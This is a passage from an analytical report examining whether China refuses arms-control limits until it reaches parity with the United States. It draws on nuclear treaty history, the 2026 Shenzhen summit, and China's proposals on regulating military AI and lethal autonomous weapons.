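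National figures are a poor measure of the PLA's own progress. The PLA calls war organised around AI "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military writers describe it as the third stage of modernisation. The first two were mechanisation, which gave armies engines and armour, and "informatization", which connected their sensors and weapons through networks. In the third, AI would sort the large volume of information those networks produce, help commanders decide faster than the enemy, and control uncrewed vehicles.

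It is much harder to tell how much of this the PLA has put into practice. The Pentagon says China is accelerating its work on military AI, and FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) also notes a growing reliance on it. But a September 2026 Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times as *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, says it is unclear which AI models the PLA uses. Bloomberg also found that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces had been trying to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. These efforts are evidence that military researchers want American hardware, but they do not show how much the laboratories obtained or whether any of their work has reached military units.

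Information about nuclear forces is even scarcer. Kristensen and Korda think AI now plays some part in many nuclear command systems. They assume it mostly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and has no role in authorising a launch.

Parity in frontier models would not give the two militaries equal AI. A drone can recognise a tank using a small, cheap model, so the PLA could match American forces there even if Chinese companies remained behind. But an eight-month lag could matter a great deal in hacking, where each new model may find weaknesses that the last one missed. The PLA also needs good data, trained operators and commanders who trust the software, and a corrupt procurement system makes all of these harder to get.

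### Does Beijing want to be equal?

Officially, China does not seek nuclear parity. Its government says it keeps its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security" and does not take part in any arms race. But it has never said how large that minimum is, so the policy has been compatible with arsenals of both 200 and 620 warheads.

Some senior American officials think China's real aim is parity or something close to it. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that China was pursuing an arsenal "close to that of the United States and Russia". Later that month Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, said China might achieve parity "within the next four or five years". Trump made a similar prediction to American generals in 2025.

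Dawn's *US says China ‘massively expanded’ nuclear arsenal* (2026) points out that Yeaw did not explain what he meant by parity. To match the American stockpile in five years, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year. Yeaw may have been thinking of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side until it expired in February 2026. The Wire China reports a suggestion that China could be aiming for that number. Reaching it in five years would still be a very large change, since China would need about 190 new warheads a year and would have to deploy all of them, along with its entire current stockpile.

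Kristensen and colleagues see "no evidence" that China's nuclear build-up will lead to parity. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, the Pentagon's highest projection, would be less than half the American stockpile, and the Pentagon has not repeated that projection since 2022. Kristensen and colleagues also quote a counterargument from Thomas Bussiere, then deputy commander of US Strategic Command, who said in 2021 that the military did not approach the question "from purely a numbers game", because the readiness and posture of deployed forces matter too. Those factors do matter, but if parity is defined that loosely, almost any large build-up could count as an attempt to reach it.

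Zhao (2024), in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*, doubts that China has a definite goal, as both sides of this dispute assume. He finds that many of China's own nuclear experts are perplexed by the build-up, and he suspects that it owes more to Xi's political instincts than to a carefully considered strategy. He reads remarks by top officials as a sign that they still prefer "asymmetric deterrence", or deterring a stronger rival with a smaller force, though he adds "at least for the time being". The evidence is indirect, and if the decision rests on Xi's instincts, the preference could change quickly.

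Zhao has since described the motive in more political terms. According to Semafor's summary of his essay, he argues that Chinese leaders believed their perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine US confidence in its own dominance. A Chinese arsenal could do that well before it matched the American one. But China would have no obvious number of weapons at which to stop, because success would depend on how Washington behaved.

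Zhao also thinks China would be more willing to accept a permanent gap if the United States could convince it that American missile defences and the American ability to destroy Chinese weapons were limited. The Trump administration is instead planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system that SIPRI says could cost $1.2 trillion. If Beijing expects more of its missiles to be shot down, it will want more missiles. Some Americans also want to deploy more warheads in response to China's build-up, which would make numerical parity harder for China to reach.

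The Pentagon says China has a larger ambition, to displace the United States as the world's most powerful country. But it also says the PLA is currently focused on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, so worldwide parity does not seem to be China's immediate aim. In AI, Beijing has promoted cheap open models that are slightly less advanced than the best American ones, which could win it customers and influence without parity. There is better evidence that China wants to be secure and to stop the United States from dominating it than that it wants equal numbers.

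### What the claim implies about timing

The parity claim gives very different dates for negotiations depending on the kind of parity.

| If the condition is parity in | China's position in 2026 | When China might be level |
|---|---|---|
| Total nuclear warheads | About 620, against 3,700 | The 2040s or 2050s, if the American stockpile stays the same |
| Deployed nuclear warheads, at the old New START cap | At most 34, against a cap of 1,550 | The mid-2030s at the earliest on the Pentagon's old projection, and only if China deployed nearly everything |
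| Conventional forces around Taiwan | Ahead in some missiles, but unsure of its readiness | The PLA's own target is 2027 |
| Conventional forces worldwide | Three aircraft carriers, against 11 | No clear date; China's "world-class" goal is for 2049 |
| Frontier AI models | Two months to more than a year behind | Within months if the lag is short and shrinking; never if it holds steady |
| Computing power | About one-seventh of the American amount | No clear date |

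China will reach parity only if the lag in the AI models row shrinks. With a constant lag of eight months, Chinese companies would match today's American models in eight months, but American companies would have better ones by then. If the lag shrank from eight months by one month every quarter, China would draw level in two years. If the parity claim is right and the lag is already only two or three months, we should expect serious talks on AI limits soon.

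If China will negotiate once it reaches parity, American officials who think nuclear parity is close should expect it to become willing to negotiate limits soon. By Yeaw's estimate, that would be in about 2030 or 2031. If parity means an equal stockpile, negotiations are probably decades away, and frontier AI will have changed beyond recognition by then.

A proponent of the claim should therefore say in advance which kind of parity matters. China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States, yet the Pentagon still thinks Beijing has no interest in comprehensive arms control talks. If launchers are the measure, this counts against the claim. A proponent can reply that warheads matter more, but anyone who chooses the measure only after seeing how China behaves could defend the claim indefinitely.

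## Did China join arms control agreements while it was the weaker power?

China joined several arms control agreements while it was far weaker than the United States, but it has never accepted a cap on its nuclear weapons. It rejected the first nuclear test ban in 1963. In the 1990s it joined the treaties against chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, and signed a ban on all nuclear tests. The claim that China won't negotiate limits before it reaches parity explains some of these decisions much better than others.

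### The test ban China rejected

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The United States had about 28,000 warheads, while China had none and was a little over a year away from its first test. China called the treaty a fraud and proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons instead.

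Signing the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty would have made it much harder for China to get the bomb, because the treaty allowed only underground tests. These are more difficult, and China did not manage one until 1969. The three original signatories had already set off more than 400 explosions above ground. Chinese leaders also suspected, with some reason, that the treaty was aimed at them. That July, President John F. Kennedy told his envoy at the Moscow negotiations to find out whether the Soviets would act against the Chinese nuclear programme, or let the Americans do so.

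China's refusal fits the parity claim, but a simpler explanation is that a country about to build its first bomb is unlikely to sign away the means of testing it. France, an American ally with a small arsenal, also refused. China later accepted the treaty's main rule while still far from parity. It held its last atmospheric test in 1980, and when it promised in 1986 not to hold any more, the United States still had roughly a hundred times as many warheads. By then China could test underground, so it gave up little by making the promise.

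### Joining the nuclear and chemical treaties

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, when the United States had nearly 14,000 warheads and China, by outside estimates, had a little over 200. The treaty lets the five countries that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967, including China, keep their weapons and forbids its other members to acquire any. China gave up the right to supply other countries with nuclear weapons or help them build their own, but it remained free to enlarge its own arsenal.

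Beijing had long denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but the treaty discriminates in China's favour. Joining is therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on its own forces. The treaty mainly restricted China's dealings with other countries. American intelligence agencies believed that China had helped Pakistan design a bomb in the 1980s, and in the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold a Pakistani nuclear laboratory magnets for enriching uranium. Dodge and Hochberg could have cited this sale as evidence that China cheats, although Washington did not establish that China's leaders had approved it. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors do not monitor.

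The European Council on Foreign Relations commentary *From declaration to feasibility* points out that the treaty also commits its members to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race. That duty has no exception for small arsenals. China still praises the treaty, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman defended it after the 2026 review conference failed, as reported in Xinhua's *NPT remains cornerstone of international non-proliferation and nuclear disarmament regime* (2026).

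China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, the same month as the United States. Members may not develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and they must admit international inspectors. The United States declared a stockpile of roughly 30,000 tonnes and Russia one of about 40,000. China declared former production sites but no stockpile. By joining, it kept its chemical industry but opened part of it to inspection and gave up the option of building a stockpile.

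This treaty burdened the leading powers more than China, because they had far more weapons to destroy. A total ban also leaves all parties equal, so the claim that China won't negotiate before it reaches parity gives no reason to expect it to refuse one. But China did accept inspectors, which is evidence against the claim that it will never allow inspection. The US State Department has since questioned whether China fully complies.

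China also benefited from the convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China. The two governments signed a memorandum on destroying them in 1999. China's Foreign Ministry said at its press conference on 30 July 2026 that the weapons still endanger Chinese lives and property.

### The comprehensive test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the strongest evidence against the parity claim. A test ban most harms the countries that have tested least, because engineers use explosions to check that new designs work. They need these tests most when they are making warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China had carried out 45. American laboratories also had better computers for simulating explosions.

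China nevertheless signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature, and so agreed to freeze a US lead of more than twenty to one in nuclear tests. If the strong version of the parity claim were true, China would have refused.

A defender of the claim can reply that China first finished the tests it needed. The United States stopped testing in September 1992. China held seven more tests between October 1993 and July 1996, despite foreign protests and a cut in Japanese aid, and announced a moratorium only after the last one. Outside experts generally believe these tests helped China develop smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles. McGuire gives much the same explanation for why Washington and Moscow accepted earlier test bans.

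The timing supports this reply, but accepting it means giving up the claim that China waits for parity. China stopped testing once it had enough data for its purposes, after conducting less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States. A government that wanted equality would have kept testing. The test ban therefore refutes the strong version of that claim, at least for nuclear testing, and fits Wu's view that China cares more about having a force that can survive an attack and retaliate than about parity.

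The evidence fits the weak version better. China has almost tripled its arsenal since 1996 without openly testing again, so the test ban did not stop it from narrowing the gap in numbers. The ban did make it harder to confirm that new designs work, and that hurts China more than it hurts the United States. It is difficult to say how much more, because nobody outside China knows which designs it would have tested.

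China's commitment to the nuclear test-ban treaty is incomplete. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it cannot take effect until 44 named countries do. Signatories are still supposed to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but nobody can demand an inspection on their territory until then. China could have ratified without waiting for the United States, as Britain and France did. It has helped build the monitoring network, and Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the head of the test-ban organisation praised China for starting to certify two more seismic stations.

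American officials say China has broken its moratorium, and in February 2026 Yeaw accused it of conducting nuclear explosive tests. The test-ban organisation had detected two very small seismic events in China on 22 June 2020, but said it could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation groundless on 25 February 2026. If Yeaw is right, China gave up less than it promised, but the public evidence does not settle the matter.

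American support for the test ban has weakened too. The Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Trump threatened in October 2025 to resume testing. The next day the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. Yeaw has said the United States will return to testing "on an equal basis" with others. If it does, China will be free to close the gap in test data, and its response will show how much it values the ban.

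### Why China refuses to negotiate numbers

China has been much less willing to discuss the size of its arsenal. In June 2020 the first Trump administration set a place for China at US-Russian arms control talks in Vienna, but China did not attend. China called the gesture "US performance art", according to a commentary by Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

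A few weeks later, Fu Cong said China would join "the next day" if the United States came down to China's level. He did not say that China would join once it had built up to the American level. Either path would make the numbers equal, but his condition requires American disarmament, so his remark is weaker evidence for the parity claim than it may seem.

Other Chinese statements have set a lower bar. In 1982 China told the United Nations that it would join in nuclear reductions after the two superpowers stopped testing and building nuclear weapons and halved their arsenals. It later dropped that figure and now says that Washington and Moscow should cut substantially before it accepts limits, as Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The American stockpile is more than four-fifths smaller than in 1982, and its lead over China's has shrunk from roughly 100 to 1 to 6 to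 1. Neither change has brought China into negotiations. China may be waiting for an unnamed threshold, but its willingness to negotiate has not grown as the gap has narrowed.

China's official wording barely changed around the expiry of New START on 5 February 2026. Two days earlier, a foreign ministry spokesman said the nuclear capabilities of China, the US and Russia were "on completely different scales" (Zhang 2026, *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*). On 16 October, after Trump said he was consulting China and Russia on denuclearisation, Mao Ning called Chinese participation in disarmament talks unfair, unreasonable and impossible "at this stage", Sputnik reported.

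One reason the United States gave for letting New START expire was that the treaty was obsolete because it left China out, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's cap on deployed warheads and its regular inspections ended when it expired. This makes it harder for China to predict how much the larger US and Russian arsenals might grow, and for the United States to argue that it is asking China to join an existing system of restraint.

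In The Star's *First Trump, then Putin go to China* (2026), the analyst Katz says China has long refused to accept caps until it approaches parity with the United States and Russia. Katz summarizes the refusals fairly, but assumes that China would accept caps once it neared parity.

Liu Chong, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese state think tank, gives a different reason for the refusals in an essay translated as *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu took part in unofficial talks with Americans in Shanghai in March 2024. He recalls an American scholar saying that the United States could accept China being able to strike back with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds. Liu's Chinese colleagues took this to suggest that Washington might want to keep the option of striking first.

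Liu still calls trilateral disarmament talks unfair while the arsenals are so unequal. But he thinks arms control need not mean disarmament, and that agreements to reduce nuclear risks may matter more at present. If officials share his view, China might discuss these risks long before it negotiates over how many weapons it has. However, Liu is reporting on unofficial talks, and one American's remark doesn't establish US policy.

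### Talks with Washington, and an agreement with Moscow

Arms control officials from China and the Biden administration met in November 2023 for nuclear talks, which Beijing called consultations. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce strategic risks. ECFR reports that the meeting made little progress. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

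The military balance hardly changed in those eight months, so it cannot explain why China joined the talks and then left. Politics explains it better. The 2023 meeting took place shortly before a summit between Biden and Xi, when both governments wanted to ease tensions. Even if Taiwan was a pretext for leaving talks that China already disliked, Beijing was still treating dialogue as something it could withdraw to punish Washington.

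China's dealings with Russia are stronger evidence that the gap in arsenals does not fully explain its refusals. The two countries have agreed to notify each other of missile launches, although Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China. China has no such agreement with the United States and has rebuffed calls for new ones, yet it voluntarily told Washington in advance about its long-range missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. If having fewer warheads made launch notification unacceptable to China, it would have refused Russia too, so its distrust of the United States seems to matter more.

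China's own main proposal is a promise by all five permanent members of the UN Security Council never to use nuclear weapons first. This would restrict the United States more than China, because China has already made the promise on its own, while the United States keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. ECFR notes criticism that the promise would be unenforceable. The proposal resembles the behaviour Dodge and Hochberg predict, because it would mainly limit the stronger side.

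### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time all three had met together. Trump had wanted talks on denuclearisation. The three leaders issued a four-point declaration, with one point on nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation.

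The declaration contains no limits and sets no date for the dialogue. Its sentence about nuclear war repeats one that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. The five permanent Security Council members also endorsed that sentence in January 2022, and Liu says China initiated the endorsement. The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, but Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

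The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start dialogues among experts, would be a significant outcome. The declaration contains the commitment but no such directives. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the Russian news agency Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon. He also said he understood China's position to be unchanged.

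Xi called for the prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons, much as China had in 1963. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that he also urged more practical steps: regular high-level exchanges, open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. Wu had found China reluctant about this kind of measure. The proposal is a small sign of change, and it will be a stronger one if Chinese officers attend the talks.

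A cap suggested by ECFR would test the two versions of the parity claim. All three countries would voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher. China could therefore accept an equal cap without giving up its build-up. If it refused even this cap, the strong version would look more plausible. If it accepted, the strong version would be wrong about nuclear forces, but the weak version could still be right, because the cap would not slow China's build-up.

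### How other weaker powers behaved

In a Stimson Center commentary, Thornton doubts that the US-Soviet agreements are a good model for the United States and China. She notes that Washington and Moscow reached them during détente, when relations were improving and their strategic arsenals were at parity. Both also wanted to save money and thought they could become more open in a balanced way. China, by contrast, relies on uncertainty about its forces to deter the United States, especially over Taiwan. Thornton wrote before the 2023 talks, but the differences she lists remain.

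Parity is only one item on her list, and the superpowers reached some Cold War agreements without it. In 1963, the Soviet Union accepted the partial test ban and a hotline to Washington even though the United States led in warheads by about seven to one, slightly more than its lead over China today. McGuire attributes those agreements to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union kept building missiles as fast as before, so its choice fits the weak version of the claim but not the strong one.

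In 1946 the Soviet Union had rejected a far more demanding offer. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, with powers of inspection and punishment that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would have had to stop its programme, while the United States would have kept its few bombs until the system was working and would never have lost the knowledge of how to build them. The Soviet Union instead proposed that all countries ban the bomb first and discuss inspection later, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. This is the best precedent for the parity claim, because the limit would have locked in the weaker side's inferiority at the most important moment of the race.

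McGuire counts the 1972 limits as a deal between equals, but the American stockpile was still nearly twice as large as the Soviet one. The two governments therefore had to agree on which kind of equality mattered, and China and the United States would have to do the same for military AI.

Japan accepted an openly unequal limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Its navy had wanted a ratio of seven to ten. But the United States could easily have outbuilt Japan in an unlimited race. In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan more secure near home.

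Japan's demands grew with its power and ambitions. By the 1930s it was insisting on equality, and in December 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty. This supports McGuire's view that a weaker state may accept limits when it cannot win a race. It also shows Fearon's commitment problem, since the bargain lasted only until Japan thought it could do better outside the treaty. If China accepted limits because it had lost hope of catching up, it could also leave the deal once that hope returned.

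| Weaker power and year | Position against the strongest power | Proposed limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | Could not win a building race | Three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage | Accepted, then left |
| Soviet Union, 1946 | No bomb | International control of nuclear technology | Rejected |
| Soviet Union, 1963 | About one-seventh of the warheads | Partial test ban | Accepted |
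| China, 1963 | No bomb | Partial test ban | Rejected |
| Soviet Union, 1972 | Ahead in missiles, behind in warheads | Freeze on missile launchers | Accepted |
| China, 1996 | 45 tests against more than 1,000 | Ban on all nuclear tests | Signed, never ratified |
| China, 2026 | About one-sixth of the warheads | Talks on limiting its arsenal | Refused |

### What a handful of cases can show

Seven cases are far too few to establish what usually makes a weaker state agree, though one is enough to refute the strong version of the claim. The cases also differed in the size of the gap, the state of relations and the kind of limit. In 1972, for example, near-parity coincided with détente, so we can't tell from that case alone which of them made the deal possible.

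The cases are also a biased sample. Governments seldom propose treaties they expect the other side to reject, so there are few examples of countries refusing demanding limits. The leaders who made China's major commitments in the 1990s also seemed content with their small arsenal and wanted to repair the country's reputation after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. Under Xi, China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, but that treaty regulates weapons sales and does not limit China's own forces.

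Across these cases, China has accepted rules that apply to a whole class of countries and leave it able to build the nuclear force it wants, but it has refused to negotiate weapon numbers with the United States. This fits the explanation that China accepts whatever leaves it free to catch up, although the test ban constrained it more than that explanation predicts.

### Why AI may be different

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a country may never have enough AI. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may deter an enemy with thousands, so China could stop nuclear testing in 1996 while it was far behind. But an army whose software finds weaknesses in enemy networks a few months sooner could keep that advantage even if the other side's software is also very good. If Chinese leaders think AI works this way, China's restraint in 1996 is a poor guide to what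 they would accept now.

Compliance with limits on military AI is also harder to check. Seismometers can detect most nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away, though governments still disagree about two small events in 2020. Training an AI model produces no seismic signal, and although large data centres are visible, inspectors cannot tell from outside what the chips are doing. Chemical inspectors also have to monitor a civilian industry, but they can test samples for banned substances. An army could pass an inspection of a drone's software and install a different version the next day.

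Giving up nuclear tests also did little harm to China's economy. A cap on frontier AI would affect businesses, hospitals and universities as well as the PLA, so Beijing has more reason to refuse it even if it feels militarily secure.

Some differences favour an agreement. China is much closer to the United States in AI models than it ever was in nuclear testing, so a freeze would leave it less far behind. Neither military has many AI systems that it would find as hard to give up as its nuclear arsenal. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have more potential than agreements on other uses of AI or on nuclear weapons alone. A government could keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons without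 reducing its arsenal or slowing its AI companies.

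## What do Chinese officials and strategists say about limits on military AI?

China first proposed a binding international rule on autonomous weapons in 2016, when its military was much weaker than that of the United States. Its officials have called for rules on military AI ever since, and in their main public texts they have not made parity a condition for accepting such rules. But the rules they have proposed would leave China free to build almost any weapon it wanted, so the proposals are weaker evidence than they first seem that China would negotiate real limits before it matches the United States.

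### A ban on use but not on development

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, at meetings on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. China set out its position there in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and thought they could not weigh civilian harm against military gain. It also expected that holding anyone accountable for what the weapons did would be difficult. Some countries review the legality of their own new weapons, but China thought this could not solve the problem, because the reviews vary and bind nobody. It therefore supported a legally binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons.

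China took the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as its model. That protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it lets states develop and own them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans making the weapons it covers. In the same 2016 paper, China warned that both developing and using autonomous weapons would make war cheaper and more frequent, but it asked for a rule only on their use.

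On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva said that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A statement on Human Rights Watch's website (2018) welcomed China as one of 26 countries calling for a ban. When campaigners asked the delegation what it meant, it said that it supported a ban on using the weapons "but not development or production", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups that want a treaty. China was still offering more than the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel, which all rejected any negotiation of new law at that meeting.

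Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military at CNAS, pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement. She concluded that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. Allen's CSIS article adds that Chinese companies, including some that the military owns, build and export weapons that they advertise as capable of lethal autonomy. He sees this as a gap between words and actions, but the companies were not breaking any promise, because China had said openly that its ban would not cover production.

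A state that accepts a ban on using a weapon can still design it, test it, train soldiers with it and keep thousands in storage. In a war, only its own restraint and its fear of retaliation would stop it from using them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and many of its members kept stockpiles in case an enemy used gas first. The rule had some value, because the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War held large stocks of gas and hardly used them on the battlefield. But it did nothing to stop a country that was behind in chemical weapons from catching up.

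China's position is therefore consistent with accepting any limits that leave it free to catch up. There are also less self-interested reasons to exempt development. The software that lets a drone find a tank is closely related to software for civilian drones and cars, so a ban on development would be hard to define and enforce. China made a version of this argument in its 2018 paper to the CCW, which objected to anything that might "impede the development of AI technology".

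### Five conditions

China's 2018 paper, submitted a few days before its delegation called for a ban, defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features. Kania notes that the paper no longer expressed support for a binding protocol and only asked for "full consideration" of general legal norms. But a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, says China still endorsed a binding instrument that year. The delegation's call for a ban suggests that it did, although China may have wanted to avoid a firm commitment.

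The next major text, the foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), was broader. China released it in December 2021 and presented it to the CCW. It asked all countries to keep weapons under human control, make sure that people could suspend them at any time, and avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences. It was also the first of these papers to ask for "self-restraint" in research and development, though each country would decide how much restraint to show.

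In 2016 China dismissed both "human judgement", the Pentagon's preferred phrase, and "meaningful human control", which campaigners use, as too vague to replace a strict definition. It has since made human control its own main principle, but has not defined it any more strictly.

China came closest to a precise proposal in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The paper suggested dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which each country would regulate in its own way. It described the unacceptable ones by almost the same five features as in 2018, and proposed banning weapons "with all of the five characteristics".

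The treaty would prohibit only weapons that have all five characteristics. Suppose a company builds a small drone that carries a grenade. Once launched, the drone takes no instructions and nobody can call it back. It attacks anyone it sees, and it changes its own software as it flies, in ways its makers did not expect. This drone has all five characteristics, so the treaty would prohibit it, but any one of the changes in the right-hand column would take it out of the ban.

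| Characteristic | What China means by it | A change that would exempt the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | It carries only a radio jammer |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | An operator approves each target |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | It gets an abort button |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | It attacks only people carrying rifles |
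| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Engineers freeze its software before launch |

Some of these changes would make the drone much less dangerous, but others would do little. A drone with an abort button would still choose whom to kill without human approval, and its operator might be watching fifty drones at once and have no time to press the button. The ban still would not apply to it. If we treat each characteristic as either present or absent, a lethal weapon can combine the other four in sixteen ways, and the ban covers one of them.

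The ban would also cover little that armies want. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so any weapon with the fourth characteristic would be illegal to use as designed. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could neither stop nor predict. Kania quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Such a weapon distinguishes between targets rather than killing indiscriminately, so the ban China's diplomats proposed would not cover it.

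China may, however, have meant the five characteristics to describe only the clearest cases of unacceptable weapons, and expected negotiators to add others. It wrote that the characteristics of such weapons "include but [are] not limited to" the five, and it asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. It also requires acceptable weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. The drone with frozen software would therefore be neither unacceptable nor acceptable, because it does not evolve but nobody can stop it. China did not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category. A treaty that banned everything outside the acceptable category would be far stricter than the one China proposed.

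China's 2022 proposal was broader than its 2016 one in suggesting a ban on the weapons themselves, not just their use. But it again cited the protocol on blinding lasers, which doesn't restrict development, so it is unclear whether China meant to ban development. China kept the proposed ban narrow, arguing that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities" and that autonomy helps weapons survive on the battlefield. Any country that expects its enemy to jam its radio links has reason to value autonomy for this purpose, whether it is ahead or behind in military AI.

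### Less talk of a treaty

China's later texts on military AI are less specific. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (October 2023) is mostly about civilian AI. Its one sentence on military AI calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude. It gives more space to what it calls equal rights to develop and use AI. It also opposes any disruption of the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", which seems to refer to American export controls.

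In the initiative, equality means an equal right to develop AI, whatever a country's "size, strength, or social system". This is not a demand for parity, because a country could have that right and still remain far behind. But the principle would give Chinese diplomats a reason to reject a freeze on frontier AI, because a freeze would take away the right to catch up. They would have much less reason to object to an equal cap set well above what either country has now.

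In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office issued a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, in which the government promises that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it says China is advancing its "military intelligence", which here appears to mean the spread of AI through the armed forces, not spying. A government can believe both if it thinks only its rivals start arms races.

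In the white paper, the government calls a binding treaty "the fundamental solution" for weapons in space and recalls the draft that it submitted with Russia in 2008 and updated in 2014. For military AI, by contrast, it wants a framework "based on broad consensus", and it does not mention a ban on autonomous weapons. The *Working paper* (2025) that China submitted to the CCW the same month does not mention a ban either. It supports further expert talks and a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI had become an irreversible trend. He too asked for a consensus-based framework, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Consensus gives every participant a veto, including China and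 the United States.

China seems to have mentioned the ban less often in its papers as it has gained strength. That does not mean it has withdrawn the proposal, but we would expect more mentions if it wanted a ban more as it grew stronger. Dodge and Hochberg's account predicts this decline, since it implies that a country loses interest in limits as it catches up. However, the account does not fit this case well, because a ban on use would hardly have slowed the United States in the first place. Recent wars may be a better explanation. The white paper mentions how drone swarms and AI-assisted systems have changed fighting, and the PLA may now want to keep more of its options.

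Two recent statements came from the defence ministry rather than the foreign ministry. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) quotes his comparison with the film *The Terminator*. He called for human control of all relevant weapons, but he was criticising the United States at the time and offered no new Chinese restriction.

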